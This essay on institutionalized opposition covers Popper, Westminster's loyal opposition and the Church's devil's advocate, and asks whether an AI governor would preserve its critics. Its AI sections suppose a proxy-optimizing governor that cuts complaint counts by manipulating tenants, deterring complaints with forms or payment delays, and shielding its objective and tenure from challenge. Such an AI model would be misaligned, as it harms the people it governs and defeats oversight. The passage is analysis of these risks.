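# Institutionalized opposition as error correction, and whether an AI governor would preserve it

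## Popper's argument for protected criticism, and the question about an AI governor

Institutionalized opposition is criticism of those in power that is built into their own institutions. Many parliaments pay an official opposition to attack the government. For centuries the Catholic Church appointed an official, the devil's advocate, to argue against candidates for sainthood. Armies run red teams, which are ordered to find weak points in their own side's plans. One argument for such arrangements is that they are fair, because minorities deserve a voice. Another is that they improve accuracy, because rulers make mistakes and learn of them mainly from people who can safely point them out. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) gave the second argument its best-known form during the Second World War. It also bears on artificial intelligence. Suppose an AI system decided policy for a population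 by choosing whatever raised its score on some measure of success. It might keep its critics because they made it more accurate, or it might quiet them because that was easier.

The term *governor* means whoever or whatever decides policy for a population, such as a cabinet, an autocrat or an AI system. Opposition to a governor is institutionalized when critics have a formally recognized role, rules that protect them from punishment for filling it, and a way to get their criticism to those who decide. Opposition is weaker if any of these is missing. A tenured economist who attacks the budget in a newspaper is safe, but no minister has to read her. A suggestion box reaches the manager, but nobody has the job of filling it, and the manager may punish an employee whose handwriting he recognizes. A *dissent channel* is any protected route by which objections reach those who decide. A parliament's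 *loyal opposition* goes further than most such channels, since it is an organized group that opposes the government while accepting the constitution, and it may lawfully replace the government.

A protest that the police merely tolerate differs from institutionalized opposition. The protesters have no official standing, no minister owes them an answer, and the permission lasts only as long as the governor finds it convenient. Socrates, the critic Popper admired most, was in that position. In *The Open Society And Its Enemies* (1945), Popper describes him as a man who would criticize any form of government while staying loyal to its laws, and adds that such criticism would be useful to any government. Socrates taught for years under an Athenian policy of leaving teachers alone, until the city dropped the policy and put him to death.

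### From fallible rulers to removable ones

Popper left Austria before the war and wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in New Zealand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he called it and its companion, *The Poverty of Historicism*, his "war effort". Both books look for the roots of totalitarianism in philosophy, and both apply to politics his idea about science that knowledge grows when people propose theories and others try to refute them.

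Popper begins by replacing Plato's question of who should rule with the question of how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. The usual answers to Plato's question (the wisest, the best, the people) assume that whoever gets power can use it more or less unchecked. Popper's argument rests only on the weak premise that governments are not always good or wise. He also believes that rulers have rarely been above average in morals or intellect and have often been below it, but he insists that his case does not depend on this.

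Popper holds that "hardly any social action ever produces precisely the result expected". A government that introduces a new tax, a new kind of life insurance or a penal reform is therefore running an experiment, even if it doesn't see it that way. People can learn from the experiment only if somebody examines the result and is prepared to find that the idea was bad. For Popper, the whole secret of scientific method is "a readiness to learn from mistakes", and he sees no reason why politics should do without it.

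The people who see a policy's results are mostly those who live under it. "Those who suffer can judge for themselves", Popper writes, and they can do so without knowing how to design a better rule. Shearmur (2023) stresses in *Popper's Open Society and Its Problems* that Popper treats citizens as potential critics of policy and seldom as its authors. Popper opens *The Open Society and Its Enemies* with the Athenian statesman Pericles' remark that few can originate a policy but all can judge one.

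Popper describes a benevolent dictator who wants to know whether his measures have the effects he intended. Authoritarian rule has to discourage criticism, so the dictator will not easily hear complaints about these measures. Without complaints, he can hardly find out whether they worked, however good his intentions. Popper credits this observation to Tocqueville, who made it a century earlier.

Popper concludes from this that a society should have institutions through which the ruled can get rid of their rulers without bloodshed. He divides governments into those that people can dismiss, for instance in a general election, and those that they can remove only by a successful revolution, "that is to say, in most cases, not at all". He calls the first kind democracy and the second tyranny, but says that his argument does not depend on these labels.

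A dictator needs complaints, but he could read every one and act on none. Popper addresses this problem in a parenthesis, where he remarks that the people never actually rule but may influence their rulers by threatening to dismiss them. The threat gives a ruler a reason to act on complaints, and if he still does not, the people can remove him and end his mistaken policy.

Popper says that he would rather live with a bad policy in a democracy, so long as people can work for a peaceful change, than submit to a tyranny "however wise or benevolent". He does not claim that a democracy's policies will be right, or even better than those of a benevolent tyrant. His preference is separate from the argument about information. Even if a ruler never erred, and that argument no longer applied, his objection to tyranny would stand because it rests on a decision to resist tyranny, not on a forecast of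 how well tyrants perform.

### Piecemeal and Utopian engineering

How much criticism can achieve depends on what the government is trying to do. Popper distinguishes two ways of planning social change. The Utopian engineer reasons that rational action needs an aim, so politicians must settle the ultimate aim, a blueprint of the ideal society, before they take any practical step. The piecemeal engineer may or may not have an ideal in mind, but looks for and fights the greatest and most urgent evils. Piecemeal blueprints cover single institutions, such as health and unemployment insurance, arbitration courts, budgets to counter a depression, and school reform. If one of them goes wrong, Popper says, the damage is not very great and the readjustment not very difficult. People also agree more readily about present evils than about distant ideals, so they are more likely to settle the matter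 by argument.

Utopians argue that social engineers should be able to plan a whole society, since mechanical engineers plan large and complicated machines as wholes, and even the factories that make them. Popper answers that mechanical engineers can do this because they have already made their mistakes on earlier machines. The plan for a new engine draws on many small improvements to old ones, and few manufacturers would go into production from a drawing alone. Nobody has comparable experience of rebuilding a society. Changing one institution at a time also makes it possible to tell which change had which effect.

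Popper had made nearly the same case in a 1940 lecture, "Ideal and reality in society". *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reposts the lecture for programmers who want to scrap working software and start again. In it, Popper also argued that a society built from scratch would be full of errors because its builders lacked experience. They would have to either pull it down and start over, with no better prospects, or mend it bit by bit. If they were willing to mend it bit by bit in the end, the violent beginning was unnecessary.

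According to Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of study notes on *The Poverty of Historicism*, piecemeal methods may extend to constitutional reform and may even alter a society's class structure. On that account, piecemeal reform differs from the other kind in the reformer's caution and preparation for surprises, not in size. A reformer who expects surprises benefits from having people who report them.

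### How a planner with a blueprint goes deaf

Popper thinks the Utopian engineer is worse placed than the ordinary benevolent dictator to hear reasonable criticism. Rebuilding a society takes a long time and greatly inconveniences many people, who complain. Many of their complaints are unreasonable from the planner's point of view, because they object to hardships that the plan foresaw and accepted. A planner who stopped for each of them would never finish, so suppressing unreasonable objections becomes part of the job. Popper says the planner invariably suppresses the reasonable ones too.

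He asserts this last step more than he argues for it, but a calculation with invented numbers shows why it is plausible. Suppose a government is 90 per cent confident that a modest reform of unemployment insurance is working. Loud complaint follows such reforms in 10 per cent of cases when they work and in 80 per cent when they fail. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a government that hears loud complaint should cut its confidence to about 53 per cent (0.09 divided by the sum of 0.09 and 0.08). Now suppose the government is rebuilding the whole society, again with 90 per cent confidence that it is working. Loud complaint is almost certain either way, with a probability of 95 per cent if the rebuilding is going well and 99 per cent if it is going badly. The same outcry should then lower the government's confidence only to about 89.6 per cent.

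A planner who ignores the volume of complaints need not be vicious or stupid, because the volume carries almost no information. But the planner also misses the content. One person in ten thousand may report that the new wells are making children ill, in a letter mixed in with others about noise and dust. Somebody has to read all the letters, pick out that one and keep insisting on it after the planner has said no. A recognized and protected critic would be better placed to do this than an official whose career depends on the planner's good opinion.

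Popper argues that, besides lacking information, planners have a motive not to admit mistakes. People who have made countless sacrifices for a social blueprint become dogmatically attached to it, and admitting a mistake late in the reconstruction means telling them that they suffered for nothing. Powerful interests also become tied to the success of the experiment.

*The Poverty of Historicism*, published in journal form in 1944 and 1945, extends the argument in sections 21 to 24. Any plan for a whole society runs into what Popper calls the human factor, because people do not behave as the plan requires. A planner committed to the whole plan cannot accept this as a limit, and so tries to change people to suit the new society instead of building a society that suits them. But the only test of the new society was whether people could live well in it. Once the planner treats unhappiness as a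 sign that the unhappy need more moulding, no result can count against the plan. Popper also observes that power is easy to centralize, while knowledge stays scattered over many minds. A planner who uses propaganda to make those minds more alike destroys the means of learning what they contained.

Moulding people to want what a plan provides does more lasting harm than failing to hear their complaints. Complaints that one government fails to hear still exist, and its successor can read them. But people who have been moulded don't complain, and neither the planner nor anyone else can easily distinguish their silence from that of people whom the plan suits.

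### Objections and replies

The most common objection to Popper is that governments do not learn. *Popper on social engineering*, a short post on a website about his philosophy, agrees that small, reversible changes are better than utopian schemes, but calls him naive about the ability of governments, including democratic ones, to evaluate results. Econlib's *fine tuning policy* adds that feedback does nothing if the person who receives it has no incentive to respond well. Market prices supply both the signal and the incentive. A baker whose flour becomes more expensive changes what he bakes without needing to know why the price rose, while a ministry whose programme fails may just ask for a larger budget. Econlib concludes that piecemeal engineering can work in contained settings with accurate feedback and good incentives, but that social policy rarely offers such settings.

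This objection is fair, but Popper anticipated it. He wrote only that piecemeal methods "might lead to the happy situation" in which politicians look for their own mistakes instead of explaining them away. In his account, their incentive to do so is that voters can dismiss them. An organized opposition strengthens that incentive because it gains from finding errors that ministers would like to hide. But the incentive is imprecise, since a voter gets one vote on hundreds of policies, years after most of them began. Ministers also lose votes by admitting errors, which gives them a reason to conceal them. Popper's claim is comparative, however, and a democratic government that learns badly may still learn more than a dictator to whom nobody dares complain. Determining whether it does requires evidence about particular institutions.

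Popper supplies little of that evidence. Shearmur, who admires *The Open Society*, faults it for leaving unclear which institutions should carry criticism from ordinary citizens to those who decide. A government can learn from an election that people are displeased, but not which clause of which regulation is doing the harm. Shearmur wants channels for reasoned criticism of policies, as distinct from expressing feelings about them, and he doubts that existing democracies have working channels of this kind. He also doesn't expect them to develop on their own. Drawing on Jürgen Habermas's history of public debate, he warns that opening a forum to more people can ruin it as a place for examining ideas on their merits, and he thinks social media have made matters worse.

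His Popperian remedy is to study how the present channels work, rebuild them piece by piece, and help citizens put their concerns into a form that officials can answer. Popper left room for this when he described democratic institutions as "always open to improvement" and warned that even good ones depend on the people in them: "Institutions are like fortresses. They must be well designed and manned." The objection does not refute the argument, but it does mean that nobody can tell from the argument alone whether a given parliament, complaints office or red team corrects mistakes.

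Criticism can also be poor, because critics may be mistaken or self-interested. A landlord who calls a safety rule unworkable may only object to its cost. Shearmur presses the point about error hardest. He argues that although expert knowledge is fallible, some theories at any given time have withstood criticism better than others, and these may show that a society cannot have two things it wants at once. Citizens who cannot follow the reasoning, he argues, will denounce the constraint as an injustice. He therefore recommends a degree of critical deference to experts, and concedes that Popper would not have welcomed it.

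The best reply is that a protected critic has a right to be answered but not obeyed. Error correction doesn't require reliable critics, just as science doesn't require every objection to a theory to be sound. It requires that the sound objections be raised and that someone check which ones they are. Self-interest can even help, because a landlord will read a rule that affects them more closely than anyone else in the city. Someone also has to decide which complaints are unreasonable, and as Popper's dictator illustrates, a governor that decides this alone is judging its own mistakes. Protecting criticism still has drawbacks, since answering critics takes time and a loud, mistaken campaign can defeat a good policy. A society that protects its critics accepts some losses of this kind to catch errors it would otherwise miss, and Popper offers no way to calculate whether the trade is worthwhile.

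Other critics dispute the distinction between piecemeal and Utopian engineering. Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, calls it a false choice. Some problems are so entangled that solving one makes another worse, so a sensible reformer will consider them together without wanting to rebuild society. Alexander borrows an image from evolutionary biology, a landscape in which each point is a combination of policies and its height is how well society does under them. A reformer who takes only small steps uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a much higher one across the valley.

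The picture raises a problem for protected criticism as well as for small steps. From the top of a low hill every path leads down at first, so every move draws well-founded complaints, and a government that yielded to all of them would never cross the valley. Critics can keep a mediocre arrangement in place as well as correct a bad one. But a government that does set out across the valley needs reports from the people walking through it, because it has never been there and its map may be wrong. Alexander's alternative adds to the side effects to watch for. It weakens the case for always moving in small steps, but leaves the case for hearing complaints about as strong as before.

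Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, finds a deeper difficulty in Popper's separation of facts, which people can test, from decisions, which they simply make. If the two are separate, reason can show that a policy fails to achieve its aim, but not whether the aim was good. Popper then risks falling into "decisionism", the view that the choice of ends is a bare act of will. Cornelissen argues that Popper needs a wider notion of reason than his own theory of knowledge can supply. Popper's practical answer was to start from suffering that almost everyone would recognize as an evil, which covers many cases but not all. Some people complain that a policy fails to achieve its aim, while others object to the aim itself. For example, a tenant may say that a new rule has failed to bring rents down, while her neighbour may say that the city should not bring rents down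 at the cost of driving families out. A governor committed to lower rents can use the tenant's complaint to pursue that aim better, but it could use the neighbour's only if it were willing to change the aim.

### What would an AI governor do with complaints?

An AI governor of the kind in question optimizes an *objective*, the quantity that its builders designed it to increase or reward it for increasing. It picks the policies that it expects to increase that quantity most. Because welfare and justice cannot be measured directly, the objective will usually rely on a *proxy measure*, a recorded number such as a satisfaction rate that stands in for what the governor should achieve.

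Proxy measures caused trouble long before AI. Alexander retells Soviet examples from *Pandora's Box*, a 1992 BBC documentary series. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev demanded to know why sofas kept getting bigger and why chandeliers were so heavy that they might fall from the ceiling. Anyone who sat under one of those chandeliers could have reported the fault, but the planners measured success by the tonnes of raw material used, and the easiest way to use more was to make everything larger. Undertakers also had to build the planned number of coffins, so if the plan called for 1,000 and only 800 people died, they still built 1,000.

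An office can count complaints. Suppose a city pays rent support only to tenants who re-register in person every three months. Tenants who work day shifts miss the appointment and lose a month's money. The city receives a thousand complaints a month and asks its AI governor to reduce that number. A year later, the city receives two hundred complaints a month.

The monthly report shows two hundred complaints whether the governor has redressed the tenants' complaints or pacified the tenants. *Redress* ends complaints by removing their cause, as when the governor opens the office in the evenings and tenants stop losing money. *Pacification* ends the complaints, or at least their expression, while the cause remains and day workers go on losing a month's money. The governor could pacify tenants by putting a twelve-page form in front of the complaints desk, by letting it become known that people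 who complain wait longer for their next payment, or by sending well-judged messages until tenants believe that a missed appointment was their own fault. Some cases take care to classify. If a tenant complains because she has misread the rule, an honest explanation removes the cause and counts as redress. But even a polite explanation is pacification if she has read the rule correctly and it talks her out of a sound objection.

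Popper's dictator at least wanted to know how his measures were turning out. An AI governor might seek the same information if its objective were the tenants' welfare and it treated complaints as evidence about that. If it were unsure of its own rules, it would then have a reason to keep the complaints desk open, because complaints would have what decision theorists call *value of information*, meaning how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before it acts. If fewer complaints meant a higher score, the governor would also have what researchers on AI incentives call a *control incentive*, a reason to change a variable because changing it raises the score. Lengthening the complaint form could reduce complaints at almost no cost, whereas evening staff cost money every week.

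Greater ability also doesn't settle whether an AI governor would fix problems or pacify the people who complain about them. Popper wrote that planners cannot have the knowledge needed to redesign a society, but Alexander notes that his reason was their lack of practical experience, which people can try to acquire. Alexander thinks the Soviet attempt supports Popper's pessimism. An AI system with the records of every household in a city might still learn things that no Soviet planner could, and from fewer complaints. The same records would also help it work out which message would make each household stop complaining. If fixing the problems and pacifying the households would both reduce complaints to two hundred, and pacifying them were easier, it is unclear which the system would choose.

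## Parliamentary opposition, a critic the government cannot dismiss

A British prime minister can sack a minister who criticizes him, but not the Leader of the Opposition. The leader holds that post as head of the party to which voters gave the most seats outside the government. The state pays the leader a salary for criticizing the prime minister, and voters can make the leader prime minister. Governments took a long time to accept this arrangement.

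### From treason to a salary

In April 1826 British ministers asked the House of Commons for money to divide William Huskisson's two posts, President of the Board of Trade and Treasurer of the Navy, between two men. They wanted to pay Huskisson £5,000 a year for the first post alone and give the second to somebody else for £2,500. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, John Hobhouse objected that one man had been doing both jobs well enough and that the change would put another paid servant of the Crown in the Commons. A former Treasurer had told the House that even in wartime the navy post took him an hour a day. Members laughed when Hobhouse remarked that people said it was hard on his majesty's ministers to face such objections, but he thought it harder on "his majesty's opposition" to have to raise them.

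The joke implied that the critics served the king, just as the ministers did. George Tierney, who had opposed governments for years, took it up and said that the opposition really was a branch of the king's government. The government won the vote by only 87 to 76, and George Canning, the Foreign Secretary, announced that he had to abandon the plan because the majority was so small. Huskisson kept both posts, and the country saved the £2,500.

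The term "loyal opposition" also had a serious use. Gerken (2014) notes in *The Loyal Opposition* that it once shielded the party out of power from accusations of treason. Its members could say they were attacking the king's ministers and not the king.

Scholars disagree about what changed. In the standard account, the historian Richard Hofstadter argues that politicians accepted opposition when they accepted that political parties were permanent. Kirshner, in *It's the State, not Parties*, argues that Britain and the United States already accepted contested elections while they still distrusted parties. On his account, people accepted organized opposition later, because the separation of powers was no longer enough to restrain the executive. A modern executive has the resources to buy off individual opponents and override institutional limits, so only an organized group could resist it.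 If Kirshner is right, a government can make its critics ineffective by preventing them from organizing, even if it silences none of them.

In 1937 the Leader of the Opposition gained a salary of £2,000 a year. The Prime Minister himself presented the bill, and its long title included a salary for "any person being Leader of the Opposition" (Hansard, 1937). Some members opposed the clause outright. One supporter called the idea novel and asked why the leader's salary should be exempt from the debates to which ministers' salaries were open (Hansard, 1937). There is a good reason for the exemption, since a majority that reviewed its chief critic's pay every year could use the review as a threat.

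### The working parts at Westminster

The government does not choose the Official Opposition, which by long-standing definition is the largest minority party prepared to take office if the government resigns. If there is doubt about which party that is, the law gives the final decision to the Speaker, the impartial chair of the Commons.

The Leader of the Opposition appoints a shadow cabinet, whose members each have a particular area of government to watch. *Parliament* (obiterj, 2026) explains that their job is both to criticize policy in that area and to set out alternatives. So if a new benefit rule is costing people money, at least one politician has a duty to find out and a career interest in doing so.

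Shadow ministers also get time in the chamber. The Hansard Society's *Back to Business* (2024) lists the main entitlements. The Leader of the Opposition may ask the prime minister up to six questions at each weekly question time. Opposition parties choose the subject of debate on 20 days in each parliamentary session, 17 of which belong to the Official Opposition. By convention, the government promptly finds time to debate a motion of no confidence proposed by the Leader of the Opposition, but it need not do so for one proposed by any other member.

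Since 1975 the Commons has paid opposition parties an allowance called Short Money. The Members Estimate Committee's *Consolidated list of provisions of the Resolutions of the House* (2026) gives the rates for 2025/26 as £22,853.25 for each seat a party won at the last election, plus £45.64 for every 200 votes. A party with 100 seats and five million votes would receive about £3.4 million. The Leader of the Opposition can claim a further £1,064,739.30 for running an office. Parties may spend the general allowance on research, developing alternative policies and shadowing ministers, but not on election campaigns, and an independent auditor must certify the spending.

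The Public Accounts Committee, which dates from 1861, looks for mistakes most directly. According to *Committee of Public Accounts (Public Accounts Committee)*, an entry in Erskine May, the standard manual of parliamentary procedure, the committee examines whether departments carried out a policy efficiently, effectively and economically, and mostly leaves aside the policy's merits. It works from reports by the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the national audit office, and questions the senior officials responsible for each department's spending. Its chair must come from the Official Opposition, a convention that the House of Commons wrote into its standing orders in March 2010. The auditors therefore have an ally who gains from publicizing what they find.

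The opposition's protection has gaps. The Institute for Government's *Official opposition* notes that many of the opposition's rights rest on convention, and that a government could curtail them if the opposition regularly obstructed business. A government can also put pressure on the opposition through its funding. White's *Short money* describes a Chancellor's proposal to cut the allowance by 19 per cent and then freeze it for the rest of the parliament. Shadow ministers also have little contact with the civil service, which holds most of the information. When the government had no majority in 2017, Labour revived the humble address, a device unused since the nineteenth century, to demand the government's papers on the effects of Brexit. A government with a secure majority can usually vote such a demand down, which leaves the opposition least able to investigate the strongest governments.

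### Two reasons for having an opposition

The arguments from accuracy and from fairness often support the same institutions, but not when an opposition is usually wrong. In that case, someone who cared only about accuracy might replace it with good auditors, while someone who cared about fairness would keep it because the people who voted for it are still citizens.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends opposition mainly on the basis of what a government owes to the people who disagree with it. People need a common decision but disagree about what it should be, a condition he calls the circumstances of politics. Because they disagree about justice as well as facts, they can't design their institutions by first settling what justice requires. As Latham-Gambi (2020) explains in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, Waldron's principle of loyal opposition goes beyond tolerating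 dissent and gives it an official place in the constitution. Latham-Gambi argues that the principle has practical benefits but that its underlying purpose is expressive, because it treats opponents as members of the same political community.

The term "loyal opposition" raises the question of what the opposition must be loyal to. Waldron considers the monarch, the constitution, its essential parts, the rules of the game and the nation, and finds none satisfactory. He concludes that an opposition party does not have to pass a test, because "their loyalty is not to be questioned but is to be assumed". Without that assumption, a government could test its critics' loyalty and disqualify the ones it feared. Latham-Gambi nevertheless proposes loyalty to the polity, which means accepting that the political community is legitimate for now and being willing to take part in its politics. The Scottish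 National Party meets this standard at Westminster although it wants Scotland to leave the United Kingdom. Sinn Féin fails it because its members refuse to take their seats there. Yet since 2005 the Commons has paid an allowance similar to Short Money to parties whose members refuse their seats, which is closer to Waldron's view.

Bagg (2017), in *What Makes a Political Theory Political?*, objects that Waldron's defence of fair procedures assumes that citizens are roughly equal and agree that they need a common decision. In real politics, many people are content with things as they are, and majority institutions do not give everyone's views equal weight. Bagg is criticising Waldron's deference to majorities rather than the idea of opposition, but the objection applies to opposition too, because an official role for the second-largest party does little for people whom both large parties ignore.

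Gerken raises a similar worry about the United States, which has no official opposition on the British model. She thinks dissenters need more than the rights to speak and vote, which Americans usually assume are enough to protect them. The dissenter is "licensed to speak truth to power, not with it", and a minority with its fair share of votes will lose every time on the issues that divide a country. She argues that the American form of loyal opposition is federalism, under which she includes cities, school boards, juries and zoning commissions as well as states. People who are a minority nationally can be a majority in one of these bodies and put their ideas into practice.

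Gerken's case is mostly about what a democracy owes its minorities, but it also bears on accuracy. When a town tries a policy the national government rejected, it produces evidence about the policy that a speech against the government cannot. One objection is that American states used their autonomy to defend slavery and racial segregation. Gerken replies that the national government can now override states, so it can stop the worst abuses and keep the benefits of local autonomy. But then the local dissenters' power depends partly on the restraint of the government they oppose.

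Westminster's rules reflect both reasons. Opposition parties receive Short Money based on their seats and votes, which makes sense if the state is recognizing citizens who disagree. A scheme meant only to catch errors would pay parties for the errors they caught. The Public Accounts Committee fits the accuracy argument better because it examines whether spending achieved what ministers said it would.

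### Evidence that opposition corrects mistakes

Vote counts understate an opposition's influence, because a government with a majority wins nearly every vote. Hobhouse's side lost in 1826 but got what it wanted within minutes. In October 2020 Labour used an opposition day to propose extending free school meals through the half-term holiday. The Commons rejected the motion, and the government later reversed its position. But the footballer Marcus Rashford was campaigning for the same change, so this case doesn't show how much Labour's motion contributed.

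The political scientists Meg Russell and Daniel Gover looked for such hidden influence in *Legislation at Westminster* (2017). They followed the amendments to 12 government bills through both houses and interviewed people who had worked on them. They traced the ministers' amendments back and found that many of the substantial ones responded to points other parliamentarians had raised earlier. Ministers had resisted an amendment and then returned with their own version of it. Parliament looked weak on the surface because ministers' amendments nearly always passed and other members' amendments nearly always failed.

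This is good evidence that criticism changes laws. It doesn't establish that the laws got better, because a minister may accept a bad amendment to save time or avoid a defeat. The Official Opposition doesn't deserve all the credit either, since government backbenchers and members of the House of Lords also press for changes. The method may also miss some influence, because there is no amendment to trace when a minister leaves a clause out of a bill because she expects the opposition to attack it.

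In a 2002 article on government responsiveness in India, the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess compared how state governments reacted when food production fell or floods damaged crops. States with higher newspaper circulation and stronger electoral competition responded by distributing more food and spending more on disaster relief. This fits the view that a government acts on bad news when voters will hear of it and can vote for somebody else.

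Nobody assigned newspapers to Indian states at random, though, and a state with many newspaper readers may also have better officials. Relief spending is an imperfect measure of relief, because food can go to the wrong district. And the study concerns the press and elections together, so it can't isolate what an organized opposition in the legislature adds. I put more weight on it than on any single parliamentary anecdote, but it only supports a claim about political competition in general.

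Webber (2016), in *Loyal opposition and the political constitution*, observes that seeking office both helps and complicates the opposition's work as a critic. It gives shadow ministers a reason to investigate the government, but also a reason to attack sound policies that are unpopular. They have little reason to expose a mistake that voters like, or one that their own party made when it last governed. Canning made a similar complaint in 1826, when he told the House that the proposal to raise Huskisson's pay had first come from the opposition benches. Tierney answered that his side had suggested a higher salary but never a second officeholder.

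That exchange is typical of how the system handles partisan critics. Each side has a motive to expose the other's exaggerations, and members who belong to neither front bench can judge between them. The system handles errors that both sides share much worse. If both large parties support a failing policy, neither gains by pointing out the failure, so someone else has to do it.

### Why governments put up with it

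Canning also told his opponents that he was doing them a service by defending the offices they were attacking, since they might soon hold those offices themselves. The political scientist Adam Przeworski built a general account of democracy on the same expectation. Losers obey an election result because they may win a later one, and winners spare their rivals because they may lose. Democracy is then self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps to the rules out of self-interest.

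A simple model, with invented numbers, separates this motive from the motive of accuracy. Let *r* be the share of future terms that a governing party expects to spend in opposition. While it governs, protected critics improve its policies by an amount worth *a* per term and cost it *k* in embarrassment and delay. While it is out of office, the same protections are worth *b* to it. Assume that a party which abolishes the protections won't get them back when it needs them. Keeping them is then worth, on average per term:

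(1 − *r*)(*a* − *k*) + *rb*

Suppose that *a* is 4, *k* is 10 and *b* is 30. Critics then harm this party more than they help it whenever it governs, but it should still protect them if it expects to spend more than one term in six in opposition. The protections are worth 6 per term to the party if it expects to be in opposition one term in three, and −6 if it expects always to govern.

The model leaves out a party's temptation to cripple its opposition, which would make its own defeat less likely. This means *r* is partly under the party's control. Przeworski's account of the losers helps explain why parties often resist this temptation. An opposition that expects a fair chance in four years will usually prefer waiting to a dangerous revolt. If the government takes that chance away, the opposition has less reason to wait, and the government risks strikes, mass protest or worse. How far this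 restrains the government depends on how much trouble the losers can cause.

A government can leave the opposition in place but take away its chance of winning. Kirshner defines legitimate opposition as seeking power through a regular and peaceful contest that no single person or group controls. Writing after the 2016 US presidential campaign, he named Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary as countries where organized opponents faced legal sanctions or barriers that made winning impossible. In March 2025 Turkish police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul, days before the main opposition party confirmed him as its presidential candidate. The party kept its seats and could still speak in parliament. But a party whose strongest candidate is in jail is less able to threaten the government with dismissal, and Popper expected rulers to act on complaints because they faced that threat.

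An AI governor that had no fixed term and did not expect to leave office would have an *r* of zero. It would never need the protections for itself, and the people it governed would have no next election to wait for. Only *a* − *k* would be left in the formula. The governor would keep its critics if the improvement to its decisions outweighed the drawbacks of having them, or if a court, a legislature able to replace it, or another outside body forced it to. Both *a* and *k* depend on the governor's design. Other sources of information would reduce *a*, and an objective that penalized it for complaints would raise *k*.

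Like a permanent AI governor, George IV did not face elections, and he still had an opposition when he was king in 1826. But Hobhouse and Tierney wanted to replace his ministers, not him. An AI governor could similarly let people attack the departments that carried out its policies, and learn from them where those policies were failing, while allowing no challenge to its objective or its hold on office.

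## The devil's advocate in the Catholic Church and in experiments

A governor that wants criticism without a rival can appoint a critic. The Catholic Church did this for about 350 years when choosing saints. The critic was officially called the Promoter of the Faith, but was better known as the devil's advocate. He offered *assigned dissent*, which is criticism someone voices because it is their job, whether or not they believe it, while *sincere dissent* comes from someone who does. Psychologists have since tested whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent, and researchers have begun to use AI systems as devil's advocates.

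### An opponent for every candidate

The Church makes saints in two steps. Beatification allows Catholics in certain places to venerate a dead person publicly, and canonization orders the whole Church to do so. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Beatification and Canonization* (1907), most theologians believed a pope could not err when he canonized someone. The Church therefore had to find mistakes before canonization, because it had little prospect of correcting them afterwards.

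In 1588, Pope Sixtus V set up the Congregation of Rites, the Vatican department that examined candidates for sainthood. Accounts of the devil's advocate often begin there, although Gray (2015) shows in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification* that Sixtus's decree mentioned no such official. The pope's prosecutor, who already brought charges in Church criminal trials, began to appear regularly in saints' cases in about 1590. Urban VIII required written objections from 1630, and a year later he made Antonio Cerri the first permanent Promoter of the Faith, as the devil's advocate was formally called.

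The Church borrowed the idea from its criminal courts. In the thirteenth century a judge could bring a charge on the strength of public rumour and then decide it himself. People doubted that he could be impartial about an accusation he had written, so the courts gave the job of accusing to a separate official. Every candidate for sainthood had admirers, who acted through a representative called the postulator, but nobody had the job of opposing them. Gray argues that a judge who has to think up both sides tends to form an early opinion and then discount the evidence against it. He can weigh the arguments more fairly if two other people make them.

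The Promoter had to suggest natural explanations for supposed miracles and "human and selfish motives" (Fanning, 1911, *Promotor Fidei*) for apparently heroic deeds. If a candidate had nursed plague victims, for example, he might ask whether she had done it to be admired. *Advocatus Diaboli* (Burtsell, 1907) describes a duty to write out all possible arguments against a candidate, even some that seemed slight. In practice, the Promoter did not have to invent objections. When the Church considered Charles Borromeo in 1610, the prosecutor acting as Promoter announced that he had nothing to say against Borromeo's case.

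The Church's 1917 code of law set out the Promoter's part in the most detail. A case began with an inquiry in the candidate's diocese, where a local promoter wrote the questions for witnesses, attended the hearings and could call witnesses whom the postulator had left out. The postulator could neither attend nor see the questions, which made it harder to coach witnesses. The Promoter General in Rome wrote the questions for a second, more detailed inquiry and sent them under seal.

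In Rome, the Promoter could object to the candidate's writings, to opening the case formally, and to the way local officials had run the inquiries. He could then attack the evidence of virtue and of miracles. A lawyer for the candidate's supporters had to answer him in writing. The question of virtue alone took three meetings, the last before the pope. The lawyer prepared a new report for each meeting, with the latest objections and replies, so the Promoter could return to any answer he found weak. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, the case could go on to the next meeting only if most of the consultors, the experts who advised the Congregation, thought the lawyer had answered the objections satisfactorily.

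The Promoter also had access to the evidence. One of his deputies compared the lawyer's summary with the original records, so that the supporters could not quietly omit an unfavorable witness. The Promoter was entitled to an answer to his objections, but he could not block a candidate, because the pope decided the case.

Prospero Lambertini's work against candidates for sainthood did not keep him from becoming pope. He joined the devil's advocate's office in 1708, led it from 1712 to 1728, and became Benedict XIV in 1740. As pope he created a similar role for marriage cases, because he had heard that judges were annulling marriages too easily and that some people in Poland had married three or even four times while their former spouses were still alive. From 1741 an official called the defender of the bond had to argue in every annulment case that the marriage was valid.

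Molinari, in *Devil's Advocate*, credits the Promoter with stopping several promising cases because nobody could answer his objections satisfactorily. In successful cases, he says, the objections made supporters investigate more thoroughly. Molinari gives no figures, and figures would not settle whether the Promoter was right, because nobody has an independent measure of holiness to compare with the verdicts. The abandoned cases do show that his objections influenced the Congregation and were more than a formality.

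### The 1983 reform

The procedure was slow and expensive. In 1907 the Catholic Encyclopedia put the ordinary cost of a beatification at at least $20,000, and that of the later canonization at more than $30,000. The procedure also became old-fashioned. From 1930 a Vatican section of historians studied documents in cases too old to have living witnesses, and many reformers wanted to apply their methods to recent candidates too.

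Gray describes the complaints that cardinals and bishops discussed in 1981. The Promoter took a long time to write his objections, the lawyer took more time to answer them, and printing each of the three reports cost money. The Promoter's office was badly overworked. Critics also found his objections repetitive and shallow. Peter Gumpel, who had worked in the department, accused the office of sometimes taking quotations out of context to make points of no theological importance.

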